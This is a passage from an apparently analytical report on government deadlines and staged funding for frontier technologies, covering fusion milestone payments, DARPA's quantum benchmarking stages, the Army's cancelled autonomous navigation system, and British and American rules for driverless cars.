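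In June 2026 a senator asked how much federal money had gone toward the airport site, and whether officials could table the milestone schedule. The department suggested that colleagues at the export credit agency, which holds the investment, prepare an explanation of how an investment differs from a grant. The difference matters for lock-in because a government that owns shares lowers the value of its holding if it announces that the company is late, whereas one that has given a grant can judge the results without losing anything more. Private investors valued PsiQuantum at US$7 billion in September 2025, according to Riley, in *‘A pathway to liquidity’ is good news on quantum bets*. That is encouraging for taxpayers, but investors may value the whole company highly without believing it will meet the Brisbane date.

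### Could anyone have told in advance?

Nobody could have known in 2012 that the National Ignition Facility's laser would reach ignition. The simulations had been wrong, and four years later the agency's own reviewers were still unsure. But officials knew that the laser worked and that weapons scientists would use it anyway, so its value did not depend entirely on ignition. Each shot also let them measure how far they had to go. Waiting was therefore a reasonable bet, whether or not the laser ever reached ignition.

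ITER has no comparable second use, and its members' continued support has not yet produced the intended results. Officials could have predicted much of the delay, because ITER is a huge construction project with seven members and its estimated cost had roughly tripled by the time construction began. Flyvbjerg's method of comparing a project with similar past ones would have suggested a later date than 2019. The method could not have predicted whether the reactor would reach its power target, which only the deuterium-tritium experiments can settle. The best time to act on doubts about the schedule was before the members signed the 2006 agreement, when they could still leave at little cost.

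Some of the warning signs about PsiQuantum were public when Australia announced the deal. Physics World reported in 2024 that the company still had to reduce the amount of light its components lost and improve its detectors. The company had also just moved its target from 2029 to 2027, as the public money arrived. The department warned of high financial risk in its own business case. These signs don't show that the computer will fail, but they were reason enough not to count on the 2027 target.

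The Australian government could still withhold its loans if PsiQuantum missed its milestones, an advantage that ITER's members gave up. Each payment will weaken that power, and so will the government's reluctance to mark down its own shares in the company.

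## Paying in stages: fusion milestones and quantum benchmarking

Australia can still withhold its loans from PsiQuantum because it did not pay everything at the start. Some American programs pay entirely in stages. The government pays for each milestone only after experts have verified that the company has achieved the agreed result. If the company falls behind, the money stops without an official having to cancel anything. The US Energy Department pays fusion companies this way, and DARPA uses a similar method to find out whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by 2033.

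### How a milestone payment works

The company proposes a list of results, such as a working magnet or a finished plant design. Officials negotiate the list and agree on a fixed price for each item. The company then does the work with its own money and submits the result to independent experts. If they accept it, the government pays. If the company fails, the government pays nothing for that step and need not agree to another.

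Suppose a project has four steps, costing $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $40 million, and the government has promised to pay 40 percent of each step's cost when it is completed. The company completes two steps and spends the full $30 million on the third but fails to complete it. The government has paid $12 million and the company has lost $48 million. Under an ordinary cost-sharing grant, which reimburses spending as it happens, the government would also have paid its share of the failed step, for a total of $24 million.

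The company has to finance each step before it gets paid, so this method suits firms that already have investors. It also requires results that both sides can describe in advance, which rules out much basic research.

### NASA's cargo program

The fusion program is modeled on NASA's Commercial Orbital Transportation Services program, which began in 2006. NASA was preparing to retire the space shuttle and wanted private companies to carry cargo to the International Space Station. It chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler and set some financial milestones, because the companies could not fly without raising private money. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise enough, and in October 2007 NASA ended the agreement after paying the company about $32 million of a possible $207 million. A few months later, NASA chose Orbital Sciences as the replacement.

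SpaceX reached the station in 2012 and Orbital in 2013. Both were late, SpaceX by more than two years, and NASA added milestones and money to their agreements. The fixed prices protected NASA from the companies' overruns on agreed work, but they did not prevent delays or increases in NASA's total payments.

NASA spent $788 million on the program, according to *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity*, by the Massachusetts fusion company Commonwealth Fusion Systems. The company credits that money with starting a launch industry that now accounts for $143 billion a year in economic activity. It has an interest in the comparison, since it receives milestone payments and argued for a bigger DOE program in *If scaled up, DOE Milestone program could truly catalyze fusion energy*.

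The comparison leaves out NASA's role as a customer. In December 2008, before either company had reached the station, NASA signed contracts worth $3.5 billion for cargo deliveries, and the companies could raise money against those orders. Engineers also knew the job was possible, because governments had been sending cargo into orbit for decades. The fusion program includes no government purchases, and nobody has built a fusion power plant. Google has agreed to buy power from Commonwealth, and Microsoft from Helion, but only if the plants work.

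### Eight fusion companies

Congress authorized the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program in 2020, and the Energy Department chose eight companies in May 2023. Negotiations over their agreements lasted until June 2024, and Nuclear News' *DOE opens Milestone fusion pilot plant program to new companies and teams* (2025) called them protracted. GAO attributed much of the delay to intellectual property. The government normally keeps some rights in inventions it helps fund, and the companies objected. The two sides agreed that those rights would begin only after a company achieved a milestone that earned a federal payment.

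The first period was to last 18 months and cost the government $46 million, with $3 million to $15 million for each company. The companies had to cover more than half the cost of their milestones, and Commonwealth puts its own share at more than two thirds. Each company also had to deliver an early, uncertain plant design, called a preconceptual design, and a roadmap of the research needed to build the plant.

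The table draws on the Department of Energy's January 2025 announcement, *New Awards from DOE Will Support Acceleration of Commercial Fusion Energy*, and on later reports about individual companies. A stellarator is a relative of the tokamak with twisted magnetic fields, and a pinch confines the fuel with an electric current.

| Company | Approach | Milestones reported as met |
|---|---|---|
| Thea Energy | Stellarator | Prototype magnet coil and choice of plasma shape, by January 2025; plant design, January 2026 |
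| Xcimer Energy | Laser | Plant design and roadmap, June 2026 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Tokamak | Magnet test, radioactive materials license and workforce program, 2025; plant design and roadmap, 2026 |
| Focused Energy | Laser | Computer model of a fuel target and a test of ion-beam focusing, by January 2025 |
| Realta Fusion | Mirror machine | Computer model of the whole machine, by January 2025 |
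| Tokamak Energy | Tokamak | Early milestones under way in January 2025 |
| Type One Energy | Stellarator | Early milestones under way in January 2025 |
| Zap Energy | Pinch | Early milestones under way in January 2025 |

Thea Energy was the first to have its plant design approved. The department had expected the designs around the end of 2025, so Thea was close to schedule and Xcimer's approval came about half a year late. Part of that delay may have been review time.

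These reports mention no missed or renegotiated milestones, but that is weak evidence there were none. A company that misses a milestone does not get paid, and neither side has much reason to announce it. The companies' numerical targets are usually confidential, so an outsider could not tell whether officials had relaxed one. The best public clue is who receives money for the next period. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request* proposed supporting later phases for teams that had met their milestones.

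Xcimer, one of those teams, finalized an agreement for up to $30.5 million in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion firm Xcimer announces fresh DOE milestones award* (2026). That amount is two thirds of what all eight companies together could earn in the first period, because Xcimer is moving from designs to full-scale tests of parts of its plant. Offering all eight that amount would require $244 million, nearly three times what Congress had appropriated for the program by fiscal 2024. In June 2025 the department had also invited new teams to apply for that year's remaining money.

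### What the payments bought

The department obligated only $350,000 for the program from fiscal 2020 to 2023, so the program barely affected GAO's figure of 1.2 percent for commercialization. The $46 million followed in fiscal 2024, once the agreements were ready. That sum was to cover a year and a half of work and equaled about 6 percent of one year's fusion budget, so the department's effort had grown but was still small.

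The milestone program's funding was even smaller compared with private investment. Fusion companies raised $2.2 billion in 2025, according to an industry survey that the Congressional Research Service cites. Two companies told GAO they had not applied to the program, and one of them said the awards were small compared with the capital it had already raised. Such a program may therefore miss some of the strongest companies, although GAO interviewed too few companies to show how common this was.

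Officials argue that the department's approval is worth more than the payments. By January 2025 the eight companies had raised over $350 million in new private money since their selection, more than seven times the federal commitment. But investors were putting billions into fusion anyway, and the department had picked companies that already looked promising. Without a comparison with similar companies outside the program, nobody can say how much of the $350 million the approval attracted.

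The milestones also provide little evidence of whether the companies will meet their projected dates. Most companies in the survey that GAO cited expected to supply the grid by 2035, and most respondents to a larger survey in 2025 still expected a commercially viable plant by then. Reviewers can judge from a preconceptual design whether the magnets, fuel system and turbines would fit together, but not whether the fuel will burn as the company predicts or the plant will open on time.

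Experiments will be a better test. Commonwealth aims to pass breakeven by 2027 in SPARC, a machine it describes as almost 80 percent complete. The department expects its best-funded companies to finish preliminary engineering designs in the late 2020s and have a pilot plant running by the mid-2030s, a schedule it called "ambitious and aspirational".

### DARPA's three stages

DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which began in July 2024, evaluates whether any quantum computing company can build a utility-scale quantum computer by 2033. DARPA defines this as a computer whose computational value exceeds its cost. It does not pay the companies to reach a common technical target because they use many different kinds of qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, and each kind has its own engineering problems.

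In Stage A, which lasts six months, a company describes the machine it wants to build and provides evidence that it could work. In Stage B, which takes a year, the company must produce a research plan, identify the risks, and specify prototypes that would reduce them. In Stage C, a government team tests whether the company can build the machine as designed. IBM (2026) described this stage as extensive testing of its hardware, systems engineering and overall design by independent experts.

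DARPA caps the payment to each company at $1 million in Stage A, $15 million in Stage B and $300 million in Stage C. Multiplying each cap by the number of companies in that stage on 8 October 2026 gives the most that DARPA could pay them for those stages.

| Stage | Companies | Cap for each | Maximum outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Google Quantum AI, Quandela | $1 million | $2 million |
| B | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu | $15 million | $105 million |
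| C | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum | $300 million | $1.8 billion |

The ceilings total about $1.9 billion, 94 percent of it for Stage C, and actual payments may be much lower. The ceilings are high enough to matter to a smaller company, and Stanciuc (2026), in *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*, reported that Atom Computing had highlighted the $300 million figure. Even so, DARPA can pay PsiQuantum at most about half as much in the final stage as Australia and Queensland have pledged to the company.

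DARPA kept its early financial commitments small. DARPA (2025) named 16 companies for Stage A in April 2025, after reading their proposals and hearing a day of presentations from each. By November, 11 of them had moved to Stage B, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025), and four of the 11 entered Stage C in October 2026. Microsoft and PsiQuantum had already entered the equivalent stage of an earlier pilot program. If DARPA had promised each of the 16 companies the full $316 million upfront, it could have owed them about $5.1 billion. The most it could owe for the stages they have reached is about $1.4 billion, though this will rise if more companies advance.

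The five companies that did not reach Stage B received at most $5 million in total. They did not all fail, since Google and IonQ bought two of them, Atlantic Quantum and Oxford Ionics respectively. DARPA also takes a company off its public list when the company finishes a stage and restores it only when it has a new contract, so a company missing from the list may still be negotiating.

### "More likely than not"

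The initiative began by asking whether a useful machine was possible by 2033. By March 2026 its new managing director, Micah Stoutimore, was quoted in DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026) as saying that success "now seems likely". DARPA is a little more careful in its standing description of the program, where it judges that at least one company is more likely than not to succeed, since the companies face different obstacles.

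This argument depends heavily on the number of companies. If six companies each have an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁶, which exceeds one half once p is above about 11 percent. DARPA's judgment is therefore compatible with an 89 percent chance of failure for each company in Stage C. If all 15 companies are still in the running, a chance of just under 5 percent each would be enough.

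The companies share some obstacles, however. They all need calculations that are valuable enough to justify the machine and that remain too hard for ordinary computers, which are also improving. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a shared obstacle stops all six companies. Each would then need about a 19 percent chance of overcoming its own obstacles to give even odds that at least one succeeds. DARPA has not published its estimates for individual companies, so outsiders cannot check its assumptions.

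DARPA's forecast is about the field as a whole, so it gives little assurance to a government that backs a single company. It is more useful to officials who need to know whether anyone will build a powerful quantum computer, such as those setting deadlines for replacing encryption that such a machine could break. DARPA plans to share its findings within the US government.

DARPA is also in a better position than the Energy Department to report bad news. It has said publicly that perhaps no company can succeed, and it would still have done its job if it showed this. The Energy Department's task is to help create a fusion industry, so a failed milestone counts against its own program. But a DARPA manager who has concluded that success is likely may find it harder to fail the remaining companies. DARPA reduces this risk by requiring program managers to leave after a few years, though a change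 of manager can also end good work, as AI researchers found when Jack Schwartz arrived in 1987.

### Milestones chosen by the payee

A company that proposes its own milestones has an incentive to choose ones it expects to meet. Commonwealth's list included the approval of a radioactive materials license and support for workforce development, neither of which shows that its reactor will work. Several early milestones at other companies were computer models. The researchers who helped set DARPA's speech targets in 1971 and then worked to meet them had the same conflict of interest.

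Easy milestones can be useful. Commonwealth, for example, cannot run SPARC on its intended fuel without a license, and Rocketplane Kistler lost its place at NASA over money rather than engineering. A good list of milestones covers whatever could stop the project, starting roughly with what is cheapest to check. If the hardest problem comes last, the government will have paid for most of the milestones before it learns whether the company can solve it.

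Making enough tritium inside the reactor is one of the hardest problems for fusion companies that use deuterium and tritium. Commonwealth's roadmap includes tests of this at a new British government facility. The department would learn more from a milestone for such a test than from another plant design, whether the company passed or failed.

Publishing the targets after each payment would make them easier to judge. Companies would object that rivals could learn from the numbers. That is a fair objection to releasing a magnet's exact performance, but a weaker one to releasing the number of missed milestones, which the department could report as a total for the whole program without identifying any company.

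### Agencies that cannot judge

Programs that pay by milestone need people who can tell whether a company has met one. The Energy Department assembled 14 independent experts, in subjects from magnets to remote handling, just to review Commonwealth's plant design. DARPA says it has built a large verification team and uses federal and state laboratories. It has extended the deadline of its call for outside verifiers from October to the end of December 2026, just as four more companies entered the stage that needs them most. In both fields, many of the people qualified to judge have worked with the companies or hope to, which is hard to avoid with so few experts.

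An agency can lose this capacity quickly, as the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations did. The Energy Department created the office in December 2021 to manage more than $20 billion for large first-of-a-kind projects, including hydrogen hubs, carbon capture and advanced reactors. The office paid for projects in phases and decided at the end of each phase whether to continue. In 2025 most of its staff left, many by accepting the new administration's offer of paid resignation.

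That May the department canceled 24 of the office's awards, worth $3.7 billion, after a financial review. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the projects were not economically viable. Officials had signed most of the awards in the last weeks of the previous administration, so there had been little time for the companies to miss a milestone. The department later dropped the office from its organization chart.

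The cancellations probably resulted more from a change in policy than from a shortage of staff, but the two problems are related. An office without enough experts cannot tell which projects are on schedule, so it will tend to approve everything, delay everything or cut by category. Companies will also trust the arrangement less. They spend their own money first on the understanding that the government will pay if they succeed, and they will ask for better terms if they think it might not.

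### An earlier date and a smaller budget

On 9 June 2026 the Energy Department released a final plan for fusion, which aims for pilot plants and commercial power in the mid-2030s. The department's *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* also states that the plan does not commit the department to any level of funding, and that its dates depend on future appropriations and private partners.

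Unusually, this target has moved earlier. In 2020 the department's own advisers expected fusion to become economically viable by the mid-2040s. If commercial power in the mid-2030s means roughly the same thing, the date moved forward by ten years in six, a slip rate of about −1.7. The change may be reasonable, since the forecasters were different and private investment grew enormously in between. But the new date also matches what companies were already telling their investors.

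The administration's fiscal 2027 request would cut fusion funding by roughly $40 million, according to *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity* (Marshall, 2026). The fusion science program received $806 million for fiscal 2026, and Nuclear Engineering International put the cut to that program at $50 million, or 6 percent. The $10 million requested for a new Office of Fusion may explain the difference.

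Elsewhere in the department, ARPA-E, which funds early-stage energy technology, committed $135 million to fusion in April 2026 while the administration was asking Congress to cut the agency's overall budget by 43 percent, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization* (2026).

Congress can ignore a budget request, as it partly did for fusion in 1983, and a 6 percent cut is far smaller than the shortfalls that followed the 1980 act. The companies also have more than $10 billion in private money, which the 1980s program lacked, so a smaller federal budget would not stop them from building their machines. It would mainly hurt work that no single company wants to pay for, such as testing materials and tritium breeding. According to the roadmap, these are the technical gaps the government should close.

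DOE promises in its roadmap to continue the milestone program, according to Orrick's *U.S. DOE Finalizes Roadmap to Accelerate Commercial Fusion* (2026), a law firm's summary. But the program is easy to shrink because the government owes nothing for milestones it has not yet agreed to, so it can stop after any period at almost no cost. Although this protects taxpayers from a project like ITER, a company can meet all its milestones and still find that there is no money for the next one. The schedule would then slip for lack of funds while the official target stayed in the mid-2030s.

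## Driverless vehicles: a missed military target and road laws that waited

The US Army also stopped paying for technology that was making progress. In 2011 it canceled a self-driving system for its vehicles that General Dynamics Robotic Systems, a contractor, had mostly built. The Army then had four years left to meet a target from Congress for large numbers of unmanned vehicles. Britain later set a date for driverless cars on ordinary roads and also missed it. The United States set no national date for civilian driverless cars and let the states decide which ones to allow.

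### One third by 2015

In the defense authorization act of October 2000, Congress set a goal that one third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. Remote-controlled vehicles would count, so the Army could meet the goal without developing vehicles that drove themselves.

The military still fell well short of its target. In April 2015 Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. She added that unmanned vehicles had been useful for certain missions, such as neutralizing roadside bombs.

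Shyu's explanation is probably right but incomplete. Congress had also set a target for the driverless share of the fleet without saying what the vehicles would do, and the Army never settled on a use for them.

### The Autonomous Navigation System

The Army's main attempt at self-driving was part of Future Combat Systems, a program that began in 2003 to replace its combat vehicles with lighter, networked ones, some of them unmanned. The program's Autonomous Navigation System, made up of sensors, processors and software, would let a vehicle follow a road, another vehicle or a walking soldier across rough country, or let a soldier drive it remotely.

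According to GAO's *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012), the Army planned to put the system on as many as 13 types of vehicle. It deferred one type in 2007 and canceled 11 in 2009, including all nine manned types. In 2010 it replaced the remaining one with a new robot, the Multi-Mission Unmanned Ground Vehicle, which would carry different equipment for different jobs, including dealing with roadside bombs. The Army canceled both the robot and the navigation system in 2011.

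The Army and the contractor agreed that about 90 percent of the hardware and 75 percent of the software were complete by then. The contractor had shown the system avoiding obstacles and following a lead vehicle over varied ground, though not at the higher speeds the Army required. It used nine substitute vehicles for these demonstrations because it could not get any of the vehicles the system was designed for.

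The percentages overstate how close the system was to being finished, because the remaining software was for some of the hardest tasks, driving faster and following a soldier safely. The system had also not reached independent testing in conditions the contractor did not control.

Before canceling the system, the Army asked a group of robotics experts, called the Red Team, whether it deserved more money. In ten days, the team compared it with six others: two Marine Corps vehicles, an Army convoy system, a vehicle from the Southwest Research Institute, commercial cars and trucks, and Google's driverless car. The team saw no justification for further investment because the system offered nothing unique in basic navigation and the Army had no approved requirement for it.

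The review had serious limits. The experts lacked time to run field tests and did not use existing test reports. They relied on their knowledge of the systems and on demonstrations they had seen earlier. At least one of them worked at the Army's tank research center, which appears to have sponsored the convoy system in the comparison. Their five measures also left out much of what the Army had paid for, such as sensors that were hard for an enemy to detect and the ability to drive backward as fast as forward. Google's car had run almost entirely on paved roads.

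Cost comparisons were also inconclusive. The Army expected to pay about $250,000 for each system, compared with over $300,000 for each of the two Marine Corps vehicles and $150,000 for Google's. Most of these estimates came from prototypes, and part of the Army's extra cost came from Future Combat Systems requirements that the contractor still had to meet after that larger program ended.

The strongest reason to stop was the lack of a confirmed military need. The Pentagon normally buys equipment only after a senior board confirms that the forces need it. The Army tried several times to get that confirmation and failed, partly because its users' priorities kept changing. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently asked for robots to counter roadside bombs, but officials ranked other needs higher.

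Canceling the robot and the navigation system released about $2.5 billion in planned spending on the two projects combined for 2013 to 2017. The contractor had offered to finish the work already under way for $35 million in 2012, but the Army declined. That may have been sensible, since the Army had no vehicle to put the system in. But GAO found that most of the Pentagon's other ground robots were not close to the same stage of development.

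### Prizes for finishing a race

DARPA, which had backed the Autonomous Land Vehicle in the 1980s, tried a cheaper method. It used the one-third goal to justify the Grand Challenges, a series of races for driverless vehicles, and paid prizes only to teams that succeeded.

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the fastest vehicle to complete a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, none got past eight miles, and DARPA kept the prize. It doubled the prize for a second race in October 2005, over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. In 2007 DARPA moved the race to mock city streets with other traffic, and a Carnegie Mellon vehicle won. DARPA also gave 11 teams up to $1 million each toward development for that race, so it no longer paid only for results.

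Unlike milestone payments, a prize has a single test set by the government, and teams do not negotiate easier ones. Teams must also find their own money, which favors universities and firms with sponsors. The races tested only driving and did not require vehicles that could survive combat, so the Army could not have met its target by buying the winners.

The races had more effect on civilian cars. In 2009 Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams to build its own driverless car. Two years later, the Army's experts compared the Autonomous Navigation System with rivals that included Google's car.

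### Robots and drones up to 2026

The Army tried again with the Robotic Combat Vehicle, an unmanned armored vehicle meant to scout and fight alongside manned ones. In 2023 it hired four companies to build prototypes, and it planned to deliver vehicles to the first unit in 2028. Army leaders stopped the program in 2025 because they thought the vehicle cost too much for something a cheap drone could destroy. That summer the Army hired three software companies, for a combined $15.5 million, to make an existing troop carrier drive itself, and wanted prototypes for soldiers to try in spring 2026. More than ten years after the deadline, far fewer than a third of the Army's combat vehicles are robots.

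Replicator was a faster attempt to build up unmanned forces. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks promised to field thousands of inexpensive air and sea drones within 18 to 24 months, mainly to counter China's advantage in numbers. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion over two years. Replicator had a clearer purpose than the one-third goal, and several of its drones were already in production. But by most accounts the forces had received only hundreds when the period ended in August 2025. The Pentagon then handed the work to a new group under Special Operations Command.

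In December 2025 the Pentagon announced another drone program, worth about $1 billion, that works more like the Grand Challenges. Companies compete in trials run by soldiers, and the winners get orders for a fixed number of drones at a set price. The first trials took place in February 2026. The plan was to buy 30,000 small attack drones at about $5,000 each in the first round, then more drones from fewer companies at lower prices. Buyers can now see what works before they commit to large orders, whereas Replicator's managers chose the products first and then tried to speed up production.

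### Forecasts for the road

Car and technology companies made confident predictions in the 2010s. The British government's pledge was typical of the period.

| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would use driverless cars within five years | A driverless taxi service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Nissan, 2013 | Self-driving cars on sale by 2020 | Missed |
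| Ford, 2016 | Taxis without a steering wheel in 2021 | Stopped funding its self-driving partner in 2022 |
| British government, 2017 | Fully driverless cars in use by 2021 | No driverless passenger service by October 2026 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Stopped funding them in 2024 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | A million driverless taxis in 2020 | First paid rides in 2025, with a company employee in the car |

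Google came closest, three years late, and only in part of one city.

Days before his November 2017 budget, Britain's finance minister, Philip Hammond, pledged to have "fully driverless cars" in use without a safety attendant by 2021, according to the BBC's *Hammond*. He admitted he had never used one. *UK budget aims for driverless cars by 2021* (2017) reports that the government also expected the industry to be worth £28 billion by 2035.

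The budget paper was vaguer. *Budget 2017*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the paper's statement that the government "wants to see" such cars on the roads by 2021. The firm took this to mean that new rules would let companies test cars without a safety operator by then. A minister could have claimed success with either a test or a public service. The Conversation's *Budget 2017* pointed out at the time that there was no public evidence that Britain was ahead of other countries.

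### Britain pays for trials, then writes a law

Public money went mostly into trials. In 2015 the government set up a £100 million fund for research on driverless vehicles, which industry matched, and backed early trials in Greenwich, Bristol, Milton Keynes and Coventry. A person inside or outside the vehicle had to be ready to take over and remained legally responsible. The trials could therefore improve the technology, but they provided little evidence about a service in which nobody was driving.

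In one of the most realistic trials, a full-size bus with a safety driver drove itself across the Forth Road Bridge in Scotland from May 2023. The trial ended in February 2025 because too few people used the bus. Ministers had set dates for the technology without much evidence that passengers wanted it on a given route.

Parliament legislated early, passing the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act in 2018. The Act made insurers liable for accidents that a car caused while driving itself, and required ministers to keep a list of cars able to drive themselves. The government's legal advisers, the Law Commissions, worked out a fuller system between 2018 and 2022. The list was still empty when Parliament replaced the 2018 scheme in 2024.

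MPs and the car industry warned during these years that Britain could lose its lead without a new law, according to IET's *Driverless taxis and buses to hit UK roads in spring 2026*. The Automated Vehicles Act passed in May 2024. It makes a company, not the passenger, responsible for how the car drives, and requires the car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Ministers set the details later through regulations.

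In 2022 ministers expected self-driving vehicles on the roads by 2025, and in 2024 they expected them by 2026. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said that the act would take full effect in the second half of 2027. The target had slipped six years, from 2021 to 2027, in a little under eight years, a slip rate of about 0.8. The comparison is rough, because Hammond had promised cars by 2021 and the 2027 date is for a legal system. In principle, at least, the government can now control the date.

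### The pilots of 2026

In the same announcement, the department brought forward the act's permit for passenger services so that small pilots without a safety driver could begin in spring 2026. The department forecast 38,000 jobs and £42 billion for the economy by 2035. In *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026), Christian Wolmar, a transport writer and longtime skeptic, objects to the jobs figure because ministers never explained it and many drivers would presumably lose their work.

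The government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), explains how the scheme works:

1. The Vehicle Certification Agency decides whether the car can drive itself safely, perhaps only in certain streets or weather.
2. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency assesses the service and asks the local taxi licensing authority for consent.
3. The authority has six weeks to refuse in writing. If it does not reply, the law treats it as having agreed.
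4. The standards agency grants or refuses the permit, and monitors the service if it goes ahead.

The first permits will last about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation*, so officials can learn from the pilots before full rules arrive.

The transport minister Simon Lightwood laid the regulations before Parliament on 23 April and the scheme opened on 15 May, but no driverless service followed. On 3 September Uber and the British company Wayve began selling rides in self-driving cars in London with a licensed driver in the front seat. They had used the older licensing route for private hire cars, which requires a driver. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported that no operator in London had completed the first stage of the new permit. The service began with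 12 cars, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers.

People disagree about who caused the delay. Anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that Transport for London, which runs the capital's transport and licenses its taxis, had refused to produce the guidance that companies needed. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, also found technical trouble, infighting at Transport for London and a political struggle at City Hall. The six-week deadline does little to help, because it starts only when the standards agency formally asks for consent, and the talks before that have no time limit.

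The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) supports caution. The committee heard that driverless cars had hesitated, moved unexpectedly and obstructed emergency services. It doubted that safety figures from American cities would apply to London's complicated roads, and it wanted Transport for London, not ministers, to issue the permits. The national safety rules are also unfinished. In September, the trade body ITS UK was still commenting on the government's draft safety principles (*Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, 2026).

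### American states go first

In the United States the federal government regulates how manufacturers build cars, while states license drivers and decide who may operate on their roads. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act without a recorded objection. It would have limited the states' power over the performance of driverless cars and eventually raised the number each manufacturer could sell without meeting ordinary design rules, such as the requirement for a steering wheel, from 2,500 to 100,000 a year. Several Democratic senators blocked a similar Senate bill because they thought it was weak on safety. Members of Congress have reintroduced versions since, including one in 2026, but none has become law.

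Federal officials have relied on exemptions instead. In July 2026 Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car. Officials promised to change the safety rules "as Zoox's technology advances", according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). The first company to receive an exemption can therefore influence the rules its competitors will face. Britain also wants to learn from pilots before it completes its rules, but its general rules will apply to everyone.

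States took very different approaches. Arizona invited companies in with few conditions from 2015. In March 2018 an Uber test car there hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, while the safety driver was looking away, and the governor stopped Uber's tests. California required separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and carrying paying passengers. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' taxi company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had struck her. California was able to suspend Cruise's permits within three weeks because it had made permission conditional.

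Other places are still deciding. In Washington, D.C., a November 2026 bill would have allowed each operator 200 cars, set a deadline for wheelchair access and given ride-hailing drivers the right to organize (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). It stalled in committee days later amid worries about jobs and safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes how states are also writing rules for driverless trucks, which have met public resistance and lawsuits.

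Driverless taxi services have grown quickly. In February 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's car project, was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Baidu, its largest Chinese rival, had reached 250,000 a week the previous October. By September driverless taxis were running in many US cities, according to the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). They were still a tiny part of the market, since Uber arranges well over 200 million trips a week worldwide.

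### Was it better to wait?

The evidence that British officials wanted came from places that had already allowed driverless cars on their roads. In 2025 Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it could not have collected the data if Arizona and California had required finished rules first. The figures do not establish how safe the cars would be in London, which would require data from cars operating there.

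If driverless cars are that much safer, delaying them leads to more road deaths. The short-run effect is very small, because Britain has roughly 1,600 road deaths a year and a few dozen pilot cars would prevent almost none of them. The larger loss of life would come later, if the lack of a pilot held back a service with many thousands of cars. But Britain has also avoided deaths like Herzberg's, and an early fatal crash could have delayed the technology by more than a few years.

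Waiting also protected the United States from a 2017 bill that would have set generous national limits before any company had opened a driverless taxi service to the public, and that might have made it harder for California to suspend Cruise. But the lack of national rules has had drawbacks. Waymo cars have delayed emergency crews and worsened traffic jams, and in July 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin of California proposed national procedures for how robotaxis should operate around fires and crashes (Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). By then Waymo's cars had been carrying the public for almost six years. Even without knowing when the technology would mature, lawmakers could have foreseen that driverless cars would encounter emergency vehicles.

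Dated targets worked badly when officials set them for things they did not control. Congress could not make the Army need robots, and Hammond could not make anyone build a safe driverless car by 2021. Officials did better with dates for their own work. The British permit scheme opened in spring 2026, as ministers had promised, even though no company was ready to use it. Transport for London has promised guidance on how it will decide whether to consent, but has not given a publication date. A deadline for that guidance would not depend on forecasts of the technology.

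## Deadlines placed on industry: waivers, repeals and postponements

Philip Hammond's 2021 target for driverless cars put no legal duty on any carmaker, so ministers could let it pass. When a law orders companies to deliver something by a certain year, someone has to decide what happens if they can't. Congress avoided that problem in the 1980 fusion act by setting the deadline for the Energy Department rather than companies, with no penalty for missing it.

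Governments relax technology-forcing mandates in several ways. Legislators can write in a waiver that an agency must apply whenever supply falls short. This is quick, but the original target can remain in law long after anyone expects it to be met. Regulators can schedule reviews, compare the rule with the state of the technology and amend it. Reviews bring in experts, but they also give companies a regular occasion to ask for more time. If these fail, the legislature can pass a new law, which can change anything as long as legislators finish it before the deadline.

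### Sixteen billion gallons

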